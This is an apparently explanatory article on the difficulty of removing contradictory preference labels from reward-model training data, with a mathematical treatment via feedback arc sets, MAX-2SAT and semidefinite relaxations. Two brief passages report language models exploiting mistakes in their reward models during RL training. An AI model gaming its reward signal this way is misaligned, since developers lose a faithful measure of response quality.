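# Contradictory Preference Labels and MAX-2SAT: How Hard It Is to Clean Reward-Model Training Data

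## Preference labels, reward models and contradictions

A reward model is a program, usually an adapted language model, that reads a prompt and a response and returns a number, higher for a better response. Developers use reward models when nobody can write down a rule for a good answer. No test suite can grade a short story, for example, the way one can grade code. Developers train reward models on preference labels, which are recorded judgments that one response to a prompt is better than another. The whole procedure of training a reward model on these comparisons and then using it to train a language model is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

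Preference labels often contradict one another. One way to clean them is to delete as few labels as possible so that a single scoring of the responses agrees with all the rest. Finding the smallest deletion is hard in a precise mathematical sense, although it is easy to check whether a given set of labels is consistent. The problem resembles MAX-2SAT, a standard problem in theoretical computer science where the goal is to assign true or false to a set of variables so that as many conditions as possible are satisfied, with each condition involving a pair of variables.

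### How annotators produce a label

An annotator usually sees two responses to the same prompt and marks which is better. Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes two common scales, a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale that makes the annotator pick one response. Developers commonly reduce either to a single bit before training, so "much better" and "slightly better" become the same label. Both responses may be wrong, since the annotator only judges which is better.

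*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of over 40,000 comparisons from the chip maker NVIDIA. For each comparison, two different language models answered the same prompt, and three to five annotators independently rated the pair and wrote a sentence or two of justification. The six-step scale ran from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. The team kept the three closest ratings, discarded the comparison if those three lay more than two steps apart, and otherwise rounded their average to the nearest whole number. Comparisons that rounded to zero stayed in the public release but not in the training set.

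Under these rules, every label that reaches training comes from three annotations that agree on the direction. Since the scale has no zero, three annotations that disagree about the direction but lie within two steps of each other must be a mixture of −1 and 1. Their average is 1/3 or −1/3, which rounds to zero, and labels of zero don't reach training. Much of the cleaning has therefore already happened before anyone looks at the labels as a set.

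Few datasets are labeled this carefully, and even careful labels are judgments rather than measurements of a fact. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says these judgments depend on instructions, culture and time pressure, and that two reasonable annotators may disagree.

### How the Bradley-Terry loss turns labels into scores

Labels are comparisons, and a reward model has to output single scores. The bridge is a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Give each response A a score r(A). The Bradley-Terry model sets the chance that a judge prefers A to B at

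P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Dividing the numerator and denominator of the first form by e^r(A) gives the second. The logistic function σ turns any gap between scores into a probability. A gap of 0 gives one half, and a gap of 2 gives about 0.88.

Training looks for the scores that make the recorded labels most probable. As Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, shows step by step, taking the logarithm and flipping the sign gives a quantity to minimize. For a label that prefers response y to response y′ on prompt x, it is

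loss = −log σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)),

averaged over all labels. If the model scores the two responses equally, the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If it puts the preferred response ahead by 2, the loss falls to 0.13, and if it puts the preferred response behind by 2, the loss rises to 2.13. The pull on the gap at each training step has strength 1 − σ(gap), so a label that the model already satisfies comfortably exerts little force and a label that it violates exerts a lot.

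In practice, the scores come from a neural network rather than a table with one entry per response. In a typical example, *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) takes a language model with 72 billion parameters, attaches a layer that outputs one number, and trains the model on human comparisons with this loss. One pass over the data worked better than several.

The loss depends only on differences between scores for the same prompt. Zhao (2026) proves in *From Approximation to Emergence* that adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt therefore leaves every predicted preference unchanged, even if the constant differs between prompts, so the zero point is arbitrary. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran one public reward model over several preference datasets. The rejected responses in one dataset averaged 12.08, while the preferred responses in another averaged −4.23. We can't tell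 from these averages which set of responses is better.

### What developers do with the scores

The simplest use is to generate many responses to a prompt and show the user the one with the highest score. Developers can also collect the top-scoring responses and fine-tune the language model on them, which Lambert calls rejection sampling. The more powerful use is reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model so that it produces high-scoring responses in the first place, less a penalty for drifting away from its starting point. With β as the weight of the penalty, Zhao derives the ideal result for a given prompt:

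new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × e^(r(x, y)/β).

Because of the exponential, if bad labels make a response's score too high by 2, then with β = 1 its odds against any correctly scored response are multiplied by about 7.4.

In the last training stage of Amazon's *Rufus-Air* recipe, for example, an open Bradley-Terry reward model scored new responses to 75,815 prompts. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares each response with others that the model produced for the same prompt, so the arbitrary zero point of the scores cancels out. Win rates on a creative-writing benchmark rose from about 39 to 53 percent. Chang and colleagues put this stage last to shorten the time in which the language model could learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, and they note that a higher score does not always mean a better response. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an early run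 in which quality peaked and then collapsed because the language model had found such mistakes in its reward model, which compared responses in pairs.

### Three kinds of contradiction

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the assumptions behind the Bradley-Terry model, including that a single number captures preference and that preferences are transitive (whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C). Real preferences often violate these assumptions.

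The simplest contradiction occurs when one annotator labels A as better than B and another labels B as better than A. No scores can satisfy both labels. With one label each way, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the two scores are equal. With two labels for A and one for B, it is lowest when A's score exceeds B's by log 2, the gap at which σ equals two thirds. Disagreement about a pair therefore shrinks the gap between the scores, but the majority still determines which response scores higher.

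A less obvious contradiction is a cycle, such as the labels A over B, B over C and C over A. Any two of these labels are consistent, but all three together would require A to score higher than itself. If these are the only labels, the loss is smallest when all three scores are equal. The three score gaps around the cycle always add up to zero, and the loss is convex, so the average loss can't fall below its value at a gap of zero. That value is log 2, the same loss as a model that has learned nothing.

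A cycle can arise without anybody making a mistake. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, illustrate this with the Condorcet paradox from voting theory. One labeler ranks the responses A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and the last ranks them C, A, B. Each ranking is coherent, yet two of the three labelers prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Changing the criterion between comparisons can also create a cycle. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) describes how to build cycles on purpose by judging one pair of responses on honesty, say, and the next on helpfulness.

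Others treat cycles as errors. In *Voting with the Graph*, a study of labels from AI judges, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) assume that the judge has a coherent ranking and that random mistakes produce the cycles. If they are right, deleting a label repairs the data, whereas on the Condorcet view it discards someone's real preference. A cycle alone can't show which view is right, because the three labels look the same either way.

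Labels can also clash across prompts, even when they have no response in common. Suppose the reward function scores a response as w times its word count, for some fixed w. An annotator prefers the longer of two legal summaries and the shorter of two one-line jokes. The first label requires w to be positive and the second requires it to be negative, so no value of w satisfies both. A scoring function that also took the prompt into account could satisfy both labels. But no scoring function, however flexible, can satisfy opposite labels or cycles.

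### The comparison graph

Opposite labels and cycles are easier to see in a comparison graph, which has a node for each response and, for each label, an arrow from the preferred response to the rejected one. Since labels compare responses to the same prompt, the graph splits into separate pieces, at least one per prompt. A set of labels is consistent if we can freely choose a score for each response so that the preferred response in every label scores strictly higher than the rejected one. *A set of labels is consistent exactly when its comparison graph has no directed cycle*, which is a route along the arrows that returns to its start.

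If scores satisfy every label, the score falls at each step along an arrow, so a route that follows the arrows can never return to where it started.

Conversely, if the graph has no cycle, then some response has no arrow pointing at it. Otherwise we could follow arrows backwards forever, and with finitely many responses we would eventually revisit one, forming a cycle. We rank a response with no incoming arrow first and remove it along with its arrows. The remaining graph still has no cycle, so we can repeat this step until no responses are left. Every arrow then runs from an earlier response to a later one, so every label holds if we score the n responses from n down to 1 in ranked order.

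Opposite labels on the same pair of responses form a cycle of length two, so one test detects both kinds of contradiction. The proof also gives a fast algorithm, which runs in time proportional to the number of responses plus the number of labels. The algorithm produces a ranking unless the labels contain a cycle, in which case it gets stuck.

In their paper on the Condorcet paradox, Liu and colleagues prove the matching result for majorities. When no pair of responses is tied, a reward model can reproduce all the majority preferences if and only if they contain no cycle. They also show that if there is any cycle, there is one of length three. This second result requires a majority preference for every pair. If annotators have compared only some of the pairs, the graph may contain a cycle of four responses and none of three.

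### Four responses and six labels

Suppose annotators compare four responses to one prompt, A, B, C and D, and give one label for each pair: A over B, B over C, C over A, A over D, C over D, D over B. These labels are inconsistent because the first three form a cycle. B over C, C over D and D over B form another. Only B over C belongs to both cycles, so it is the only label whose deletion alone could make the rest consistent. Deleting it is enough, because the order C, A, D, B satisfies the other five labels.

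Those five labels are a maximum consistent subset, meaning a consistent subset with as many labels as possible. In graph theory terms, they form a maximum acyclic subgraph. The one deleted label forms a minimum feedback arc set, the smallest set of arrows whose removal breaks every cycle.

A natural shortcut is to go down the list and keep each label unless it closes a cycle with the labels already kept. This greedy method keeps A over B and B over C, drops C over A, keeps A over D and C over D, and drops D over B.

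| Label | Best subset (order C, A, D, B) | Greedy subset (order A, B, C, D) |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | kept | kept |
| B over C | deleted | kept |
| C over A | kept | deleted |
| A over D | kept | kept |
| C over D | kept | kept |
| D over B | kept | deleted |

The greedy method keeps four labels. This set is maximal, meaning that restoring either deleted label would create a cycle, but it is not maximum, because the method accepted B over C too early. If C over A had come before B over C in the list, the method would have kept five labels.

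### Why choosing the deletions is hard

An algorithm's approximation ratio is the share of the best possible value that it is guaranteed to reach on every input, so a single bad input can lower the ratio however well the algorithm does elsewhere. In the four-response example, the greedy method reaches four-fifths of the best possible value, so its ratio is at most 0.8. It could be lower, because the method may do worse on other inputs.

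The greedy method does much worse on longer lists. Suppose there are ten responses, numbered 1 to 10, and the first nine labels on the list are 1 over 2, 2 over 3, and so on up to 9 over 10. In each of the other 36 pairs, the higher-numbered response wins. The greedy method accepts the first nine labels and then has to reject the other 36, although the order from 10 down to 1 would satisfy all 36. It therefore satisfies at most a quarter as many labels as the best order. With a hundred responses in the same pattern, the share is about 2 percent, and it approaches zero as the number of responses grows.

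Trying every order finds the maximum. Four responses have 24 orders and ten have about 3.6 million, which a computer handles easily, but twenty have about 2.4 × 10^18. Computer scientists call an algorithm efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. Trying every order is not efficient in this sense, because the number of orders grows faster than any fixed power of the number of responses.

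Whether anything much better exists is a question about the classes P and NP. P contains the yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. NP contains those for which an algorithm can check a proposed proof of a "yes" in polynomial time. The problem of deciding whether one can keep at least k of these labels is in NP, because the proof is a list of k labels, which the cycle test checks quickly. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, which would make P equal to NP. Most researchers believe the two classes differ.

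Finding a maximum acyclic subgraph is NP-hard, so Liu and colleagues use an approximate method in their work on AI judges. NP-hardness means that, unless P equals NP, no algorithm can efficiently find the best deletion for every set of labels as the sets grow. It does not make any particular set difficult, and the four-response example took only a few lines to solve.

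## Writing preference labels as a constraint problem

Each condition in a MAX-2SAT instance is a clause that joins two literals with "or". A literal is a variable or its negation, so the clause x ∨ ¬y holds unless x is false and y is true. The usual definition also allows clauses with a single literal. Whether a set of preference labels is a MAX-2SAT instance depends on what the variables stand for, and the natural choices lead to problems of very different difficulty.

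### Good or bad, with ties allowed

The variable a is true if response A is good and false if it is bad, and b, c and d work the same way for responses B, C and D. If the label "A over B" means only that A is at least as good as B, it rules out only the case where A is bad and B is good, so it becomes the clause a ∨ ¬b. A set of labels is then a MAX-2SAT instance with one clause per label.

This instance is useless for cleaning. Every clause contains an unnegated variable, so calling every response good satisfies them all. This includes the clauses from opposite labels and cycles, so no label ever has to be removed.

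We could try to prevent this by adding absolute judgments, such as the clause a for a response we know is good and ¬d for one we know is bad. The problem is then no longer trivial, but it is still easy. For each label A over B, we draw an arrow from B to A. We then add a start node with an arrow to every known good response, and an end node with an arrow from every known bad one. If the start counts as good and the end as bad, the broken clauses are exactly the arrows that run from a good node to a bad node. Minimizing their number is the minimum cut problem, which can be solved in polynomial time.

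Guruswami (2009), in *Approximability of CSPs*, states a general theorem for problems where we fix the permitted types of constraint on true-or-false variables and try to satisfy as many constraints as possible. Such a problem is solvable in polynomial time if setting every variable to true satisfies every type, if setting every variable to false does, or if every type has the form "all of these variables are true, or all of those are false". If none of these conditions holds, there is some ratio below 1 that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee, unless P equals NP. The clause a ∨ ¬b meets all three conditions, so a problem with only clauses of this type is solvable in polynomial time. Khanna, Sudan and colleagues (1998), in *The Approximability of Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, extended this line of work to other goals, such as minimizing the number of broken constraints.

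### Good or bad, without ties

A reward model should score the preferred response, A, strictly higher than the rejected response, B. If the only possible scores are good and bad, A must be good and B must be bad, which is written a ∧ ¬b. This constraint meets none of the three conditions, so the problem is hard.

The task is now to divide the responses in the comparison graph into a good group and a bad group so that as many arrows as possible run from good to bad. Computer scientists call this problem MAX DI-CUT, for maximum directed cut. In the four-response example, calling A and C good and B and D bad satisfies three of the six labels (A over B, A over D and C over D). No other division satisfies more, although the best ranking satisfied five.

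Marking each response good or bad by a coin toss satisfies a quarter of the labels on average, because a label holds when A is good and B is bad, and each of these has probability one half. *Algorithms for the preordering problem* (2025) uses this argument and also gives a version without randomness that always satisfies at least a quarter of the labels. The paper uses the result as a step toward a different problem, clustering and ordering accounts on a social network.

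Brakensiek, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Separating MAX 2-AND, MAX DI-CUT and MAX CUT*, found a much better algorithm for MAX DI-CUT, with an approximation ratio of at least 0.87446. They also showed that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than 0.87461 if P differs from NP and the unique games conjecture holds. Subhash Khot posed this conjecture in 2002 about the hardness of another two-variable constraint problem. Aaronson (2026) recounts in *The Mathocalypse* that OpenAI released a proof of it with a computer-checked certificate in October 2026, so the 0.87461 limit now depends only on P differing from NP. Earlier work that didn't rely on the conjecture had ruled out only ratios above 12/13, or about 0.923.

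MAX DI-CUT is a special case of MAX 2-AND, in which a constraint can be any two literals joined by "and". For preference data, MAX 2-AND would also cover judgments such as "A and B are both good". The threshold for MAX 2-AND is between 0.87414 and 0.87435, slightly but definitely below that of MAX DI-CUT.

Neither problem has the "or" of MAX-2SAT, but each strict label a ∧ ¬b can be replaced with two MAX-2SAT clauses, a and ¬a ∨ ¬b. If A is good and B is bad, both clauses hold. In each of the other three cases, exactly one does. A rating that satisfies s of m labels therefore satisfies m + s of the 2m clauses, so an exact MAX-2SAT solver will find a good-or-bad rating that satisfies the most labels.

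An approximation guarantee for clauses becomes weaker when converted to labels. The best possible ratio for MAX-2SAT is about 0.940, according to Brakensiek, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *No polynomial-time 7/8-approximation algorithm for MAX SAT*. Suppose the best rating satisfies a quarter of the m labels, and therefore 1.25m clauses. An algorithm with ratio 0.94 is guaranteed to satisfy 1.175m clauses, which corresponds to only 0.175m labels, or 70 percent of the best. The clause ratio is inflated because m clauses hold under any rating. An algorithm designed for MAX DI-CUT guarantees 87 percent of the best on the same labels.

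### Ratings on more than two levels

With more levels, we can satisfy more labels. In *On the Approximability of Digraph Ordering*, Kenkre, Pandit and colleagues (2015) study how to give every node a level from 1 to k so that as many arrows as possible run in the right direction between different levels. This problem is MAX DI-CUT when k = 2, and it becomes finding a maximum consistent subset when there are as many levels as responses.

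If we assign each response one of k levels uniformly at random, A and B tie with probability 1/k. Otherwise each is equally likely to be higher, so a strict label holds with probability (1 − 1/k)/2 = (k − 1)/(2k). This probability is 25 percent for two levels and 40 percent for five, and it approaches 50 percent as k grows.

| Levels | Average share of labels that a random rating satisfies | Best rating of the four responses | Labels satisfied |
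|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/4 | A and C above B and D | 3 of 6 |
| 3 | 1/3 | A and C at the top, then D, then B | 4 of 6 |
| 4 | 3/8 | C, then A, then D, then B | 5 of 6 |

Contradictions account for only the last unsatisfied label. The others are unsatisfied because the scale has too few levels. Kenkre and colleagues prove that k levels can satisfy every label exactly when the comparison graph has no cycle and no path of k arrows. Each arrow on a path must drop by at least one level, so a path of k arrows needs k + 1 levels. Conversely, if the graph has neither, k levels are enough, because we can place each response according to the length of the longest path that leads to it. The five labels that remain in the four-response example include the path from C to A to D to B, which has three arrows, so three levels can't satisfy all five.

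A short scale can do much more damage than this. *Beating the Random Ordering Is Hard* (Guruswami, Håstad and colleagues, 2011) uses comparison graphs with no cycles, so a full ranking satisfies every label. Yet for any fixed number of levels, if there are enough responses, the best rating scores barely above one half, even if a tie earns half credit, and random rating scores exactly one half under that rule. In these graphs, labels connect responses an odd number of places apart in the true ranking, with a weight roughly inversely proportional to the distance. A rating that cuts the ranking into a few large blocks fails to separate close responses within each block, and one that separates close neighbors everywhere gets the distant comparisons wrong. The construction requires an enormous number of responses, so it has little bearing on a prompt with only a handful.

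Even when preference labels don't contradict each other, it is hard to choose the fewest to discard so that the rest fit a scale with few levels. In *A Randomized Rounding Approach for DAG Edge Deletion*, Kalantarzadeh, Klein and Reis (2025) study the problem of deleting as few arrows as possible from a graph with no cycles so that k levels suffice. Their algorithm deletes at most 0.549(k + 1) times the minimum, or about 3.3 times for a five-level scale. Earlier work had shown that, if the unique games conjecture is true, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a factor below 2 for five levels. A reward model avoids this problem because its scores are real numbers, but anyone who converts comparisons into star ratings faces it.

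For every k, Kenkre and colleagues give a method that satisfies, on average, at least half as many labels as the best rating. It first solves a relaxed problem in which a response can be, say, 70 percent at level 4 and 30 percent at level 2, and labels can receive fractional credit. It then draws each response's level at random, with probability one half from these fractions and otherwise uniformly from all levels. Each label holds with a probability of at least half its fractional credit, and the total credit is at least the number of labels that the best rating satisfies. For two levels, we have seen that a ratio of 0.874 is possible. Kalantarzadeh and colleagues note that the exact threshold for other fixed values of k is unknown, but that it tends to one half as k grows.

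### One variable per pair of responses

We can encode a full ranking with true-or-false variables by using one variable for each pair of responses instead of one for each response. Let p(AB) be true if A ranks above B and false if B ranks above A. Each label is then a clause with a single literal, p(AB) for the label A over B and ¬p(AB) for B over A, so opposite labels now conflict.

Nothing so far stops p(AB), p(BC) and ¬p(AC) from all being true, although together they describe a cycle. We need two more clauses for every three responses:

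¬p(AB) ∨ ¬p(BC) ∨ p(AC)

p(AB) ∨ p(BC) ∨ ¬p(AC)

The three variables have eight possible settings. Six are rankings of A, B and C, and two are cycles, one in each direction. Each clause excludes one of the cycles. Cussens (2012), in *Bayesian network learning by compiling to weighted MAX-SAT*, uses the same clauses. Excluding cycles of length three also excludes longer ones because the variables give an order for every pair, just as complete majority preferences do.

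Unlike the labels, these transitivity clauses must all be satisfied. Take the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A. If we count all five clauses equally, a real ranking scores at most four, from two labels and both transitivity clauses. The circular assignment, which isn't a valid ranking, also scores four, from three labels and one transitivity clause. If a second annotator gives the same three labels, the circular assignment scores seven and the best real ranking scores six.

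The appropriate problem is therefore partial MaxSAT. *Reliable Reasoning with Large Language Models via Preference-Based Maximum Satisfiability* (2026) defines it by dividing the clauses into hard ones, which must hold, and soft ones, of which we satisfy as many as possible. Here the transitivity clauses are hard and the labels are soft. In the weighted version, each soft clause has a weight, so one clause of weight 3 can represent three annotators who all prefer A to B.

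Partial MaxSAT with three-literal clauses is not MAX-2SAT, and no set of hard two-literal clauses can replace the three-literal clauses that rule out cycles. Suppose three assignments all satisfy a two-literal clause, and we form a fourth by taking the majority value of each variable. Each of the three makes at least one of the clause's two literals true, so one of those literals is true in at least two of them, and therefore in the majority assignment, which also satisfies the clause. The Condorcet paradox uses the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Any set of two-literal clauses satisfied by all three rankings is also satisfied by their majority, which is the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A. Auxiliary variables don't help, because we can take the majority of those too.

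Some data can still be easier to handle. In *Recovering Single-Crossing Preferences From Approval Ballots* (2023), finding an ordering that fits a set of ballots involves the same three-literal clauses, but the constraints from such ballots have enough structure for a polynomial-time algorithm.

The pair encoding grows quickly. Ten responses need 45 variables and 240 hard clauses, while a hundred need 4,950 and 323,400. When annotators have compared only a few of the pairs, it takes fewer clauses to record which responses are connected by a path of kept labels. *Propositional Encodings of Acyclicity and Reachability by using Vertex Elimination* (2021) describes such an encoding, in which the number of clauses grows with the number of nodes times the number of arrows. For a hundred responses and 300 labels, that product is 30,000.

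Solvers can at least approximately solve instances of this size. Cussens used MaxWalkSat, a program that repeatedly flips variables in search of a better assignment, to learn Bayesian networks. These are diagrams of how variables depend on one another, and they must not contain cycles. The largest instance had 60 nodes and 269,367 clauses in the larger of two encodings. MaxWalkSat usually found a network that scored higher than the one that had generated the data. Encoding a total order worked better than encoding which nodes are ancestors of which, and the longest run took 32 minutes. However, this kind of search can't prove that no better assignment exists.

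### Which direction transfers hardness

A reduction from problem X to problem Y is a fast translation of every instance of X into an instance of Y, so that solving the Y instance also solves the X instance. It shows that X is no harder than Y. The encodings so far translate labels into constraints, so they show that we can clean labels with a constraint solver. They don't show that cleaning labels is hard, because easy problems also translate into hard ones. For example, we could write a hundred responses with consistent labels as a partial MaxSAT instance with 323,400 hard clauses, but the cycle test would rank them almost instantly.

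To prove that cleaning is hard, we have to translate every instance of a problem already known to be hard, such as MAX-2SAT, into labels. *Streaming Algorithms via Local Algorithms for Maximum Directed Cut* (2024) mentions a simple translation from MAX CUT, the NP-hard problem of dividing the nodes of an undirected graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them. Each edge is replaced with two opposite arrows, which in preference data are a pair of labels, A over B and B over A. A good-or-bad rating satisfies one of the two labels if A and B are in different groups and neither if they are in the same one. The number of satisfied labels therefore equals the number of edges cut, so approximation ratios carry over unchanged, unlike in the translation with the m extra clauses. Since no efficient algorithm can guarantee a ratio above about 0.87856 for MAX CUT, none can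 for good-or-bad ratings either.

The same labels make finding the best full ranking trivial. Every ranking satisfies exactly one label of each opposite pair, so all rankings are equally good. The proof that good-or-bad rating is hard therefore doesn't show that ranking is hard, which would require a separate proof.

*Determining a Slater Winner is Complete for Parallel Access to NP* (2021) gives a translation from logical formulas to tournaments, which are graphs with exactly one arrow between every two nodes. Each true-or-false variable becomes a section of the tournament that includes three groups of nodes, D, E and F. The arrows run from D to E, from E to F and from F back to D, so every ranking must violate the arrows between two of the groups. The order D, E, F stands for true, and the orders E, F, D and F, D, E stand for false. Other groups of nodes represent the formula's clauses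 and are arranged so that the best ranking corresponds to a satisfying assignment if there is one. Finding a maximum consistent subset is therefore hard even if annotators compare every pair exactly once, so that no two labels directly contradict each other.

MAX-2SAT and label cleaning both involve constraints on pairs, and in both it is easy to tell whether all the constraints can be satisfied at once by looking for cycles. A clause x ∨ y means that if x is false then y is true, and if y is false then x is true. If we draw these implications as arrows between literals, all the clauses can be satisfied together unless some variable lies on a cycle with its own negation.

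The approximation threshold of 0.940 applies only to MAX-2SAT. It is 0.874 for strict good-or-bad ratings, and for full rankings no efficient algorithm can guarantee any fixed ratio above one half. Guruswami and colleagues explain why we shouldn't expect rankings to behave like MAX-2SAT. If every constraint involves two variables and each variable has a fixed number of possible values, some efficient algorithm always beats a random assignment. But a ranking of n responses needs n positions, so the number of possible values grows with the data.

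## How well MAX-2SAT can be solved approximately

Checking whether all the clauses of a MAX-2SAT instance can be satisfied at once is easy. If they can't, finding an assignment that satisfies as many as possible is NP-hard, although efficient algorithms can guarantee 94 percent of the maximum. When the data is nearly consistent, an algorithm can meet this guarantee and still delete many times more clauses than necessary.

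### Satisfying every clause

In the implication graph, each clause x ∨ y becomes two arrows between literals, from ¬x to y and from ¬y to x. Take the clauses

a ∨ b, ¬a ∨ b, ¬b ∨ c.

The arrows lead from ¬b to a and then to b. If b were false, it would also have to be true, so b must be true. The arrows from b lead to c and stop there. Setting b and c to true therefore satisfies all three clauses, whatever the value of a.

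Adding a fourth clause, ¬b ∨ ¬c, creates an arrow from c to ¬b. The arrows then form a cycle from b to c to ¬b to a and back to b. Since this cycle contains both b and ¬b, neither value of b can satisfy all four clauses.

The same search solves any instance. It picks a variable x that has no value yet and chooses whichever of x and ¬x does not lead to its own negation. At least one of them qualifies unless both lie on the same cycle. The search makes that literal and every literal it leads to true, then repeats until every variable has a value. Every clause then holds, because whenever one literal of a clause is false, an arrow forces the other to be true.

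The search never makes a literal and its negation both true. The arrows come in mirrored pairs, so if u leads to w, then ¬w leads to ¬u. If u led to both w and ¬w, it would therefore lead to ¬u, but we chose a u that doesn't. It also can't lead to a literal w that an earlier round made false. That round made ¬w true, and since ¬w leads to ¬u, it would have given u's variable a value before we chose u. Each round takes time at most proportional to the size of the graph, and there is at most one round per variable.

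### Satisfying as many clauses as possible

Every assignment in the four-clause example satisfies exactly three clauses. If b is false, exactly one of the first two clauses fails, and if b is true, exactly one of the last two fails.

Finding the maximum is hard in general, as Garey, Johnson and Stockmeyer proved in 1976. One way to see this is to translate MAX CUT into MAX-2SAT by replacing each edge between A and B with the clauses a ∨ b and ¬a ∨ ¬b, which together mean that exactly one of the two is good. Both clauses hold if A and B are in different groups, and exactly one holds if they are in the same group. A division that cuts k of m edges therefore satisfies m + k of the 2m clauses, so an exact solver for MAX-2SAT would also solve MAX CUT.

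If every clause has two different variables, setting each variable by a coin toss satisfies three quarters of the clauses on average, because a clause fails only if both its literals are false, which happens a quarter of the time. We can avoid relying on chance by fixing the variables one at a time, always choosing the value that gives the higher average number of satisfied clauses if coin tosses decide the rest. This average never falls, so the final assignment satisfies at least three quarters of the clauses.

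If each variable is set by a coin toss, a clause with a single literal is satisfied only half the time. Brakensiek, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *No polynomial-time 7/8-approximation algorithm for MAX SAT* that Yannakakis first reached a ratio of 3/4 for instances with such clauses, using network flows, and that Goemans and Williamson soon did the same with linear programming.

The four-clause example shows that no algorithm can guarantee satisfying more than three quarters of *all* the clauses. Proving a better ratio requires a better estimate of how many clauses the best assignment satisfies. Linear programming doesn't provide one. It gives each variable a value between 0 and 1 and each clause a credit equal to the sum of its literals' values, capped at 1. If every variable is set to one half, every two-literal clause gets full credit, so the estimate for the four-clause example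 is 4, although no assignment satisfies more than three clauses.

### Replacing truth values with vectors

*Improved Approximation Algorithms for Maximum Cut and Satisfiability Problems Using Semidefinite Programming* (Goemans and Williamson, 1995) gave a better estimate and a way to turn it into an assignment. Their method has three steps.

The first step rewrites the problem with numbers that are either 1 or −1. Each variable a gets a number y(a), and an extra number y(0) stands for "true", so that a is true if y(a) = y(0). The value of the clause a ∨ b is then

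(3 + y(0)y(a) + y(0)y(b) − y(a)y(b)) / 4,

which is 1 if at least one of the variables is true and 0 if both are false. For a negated variable, the sign of its number flips. Nothing has become easier yet, since maximizing the total over all choices of 1 and −1 is still MAX-2SAT.

The second step replaces each number y with a vector v of length 1, in as many dimensions as necessary, and each product of two numbers with the dot product of their vectors, which is the cosine of the angle between them. Every ordinary assignment is still available, with true variables pointing in the same direction as v(0) and false ones in the opposite direction, so the new maximum is at least as high as the old one. This relaxed problem is a semidefinite program. Its unknowns are the dot products, which enter the total linearly, and the main constraint is that they must come from actual vectors. An efficient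 algorithm can solve it to any desired accuracy. In the four-clause example, the dot products cancel when we add up the clauses, which leaves 12/4 = 3, the correct maximum.

The third step turns the vectors back into truth values. Nearby vectors should usually get the same value and opposite vectors different values, as Makarychev and Makarychev explain in a survey of such algorithms. Goemans and Williamson choose a random hyperplane through the origin and make a variable true if its vector is on the same side as v(0). The chance that the hyperplane separates two vectors is the angle between them divided by 180 degrees.

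Suppose an annotator has recorded, for every pair among three responses A, B and C, that exactly one of the two is good. This gives six clauses, two for each pair. Two of the responses must share a rating, so at most five clauses can hold. The two clauses for A and B have a combined relaxed value of (3 − v(a)·v(b))/2. The total is largest when the three vectors lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another. Each dot product is then −1/2, so each pair contributes 1.75 and the relaxed maximum is 5.25. A random hyperplane puts two of the vectors on one side and one on the other, so the rounded assignment satisfies the maximum of five clauses.

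The general guarantee comes from splitting a clause's relaxed value into three parts:

(1 + v(0)·v(a))/4 + (1 + v(0)·v(b))/4 + (1 − v(a)·v(b))/4.

If v(a) and v(b) are at an angle θ in radians, the last part equals (1 − cos θ)/4. After rounding it is worth 1/2 if the hyperplane separates the two vectors and 0 otherwise, which is θ/(2π) on average. Dividing the second quantity by the first gives

(2/π) × θ / (1 − cos θ).

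This ratio has a minimum of 0.87856, at about 134 degrees. The first two parts have the same minimum, by symmetry. Rounding therefore keeps, on average, at least 0.87856 of the relaxed total, which is at least the number of clauses that the best assignment satisfies.

The relaxed total also limits how far any assignment for the same instance can be from the best. Goemans and Williamson used this bound in experiments with MAX CUT, trying 50 hyperplanes per graph on random graphs with 50 to 200 nodes and keeping the best cut. The cuts were usually within 4 percent of the relaxed maximum and never more than 9 percent below it. On ten graphs built from distances between cities, the cuts were within half a percent. Anyone who cleans labels with a constraint solver could report the same kind of bound for their own data, and it may be much better than the worst-case ratio.

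### From 0.878 to 0.940

Feige and Goemans (1995) then raised the ratio to 0.931 in *Approximating the Value of Two Prover Proof Systems* by changing both the relaxation and the rounding.

The original relaxation can give a clause too much credit. Suppose the only clause is a ∨ b, and put v(a) and v(b) at 60 degrees on either side of v(0). The formula gives (3 + 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2)/4 = 9/8, although a single clause can't be worth more than 1. An algorithm that proves its ratio by comparison with this relaxation can't get beyond 8/9. Feige and Goemans added inequalities that hold for all real truth values, such as

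v(0)·v(a) + v(0)·v(b) − v(a)·v(b) ≤ 1,

which caps the value of a ∨ b at 1. With these inequalities, the relaxed maximum equals the number of clauses exactly when some assignment satisfies them all, so the method also covers the easy case.

The original rounding ignores how close each vector is to v(0). Goemans and Williamson's worst case occurs only when two of the three dot products in a clause such as ¬a ∨ ¬b are about −0.69 and the third is 1. In that case, giving each variable the truth value its vector leans toward always satisfies the clause, so using this simpler rule a small part of the time improves the worst case. Feige and Goemans biased all of the rounding toward v(0), for instance by drawing the hyperplane from a skewed distribution or by moving each vector before the cut. They found the value of 0.931 numerically.

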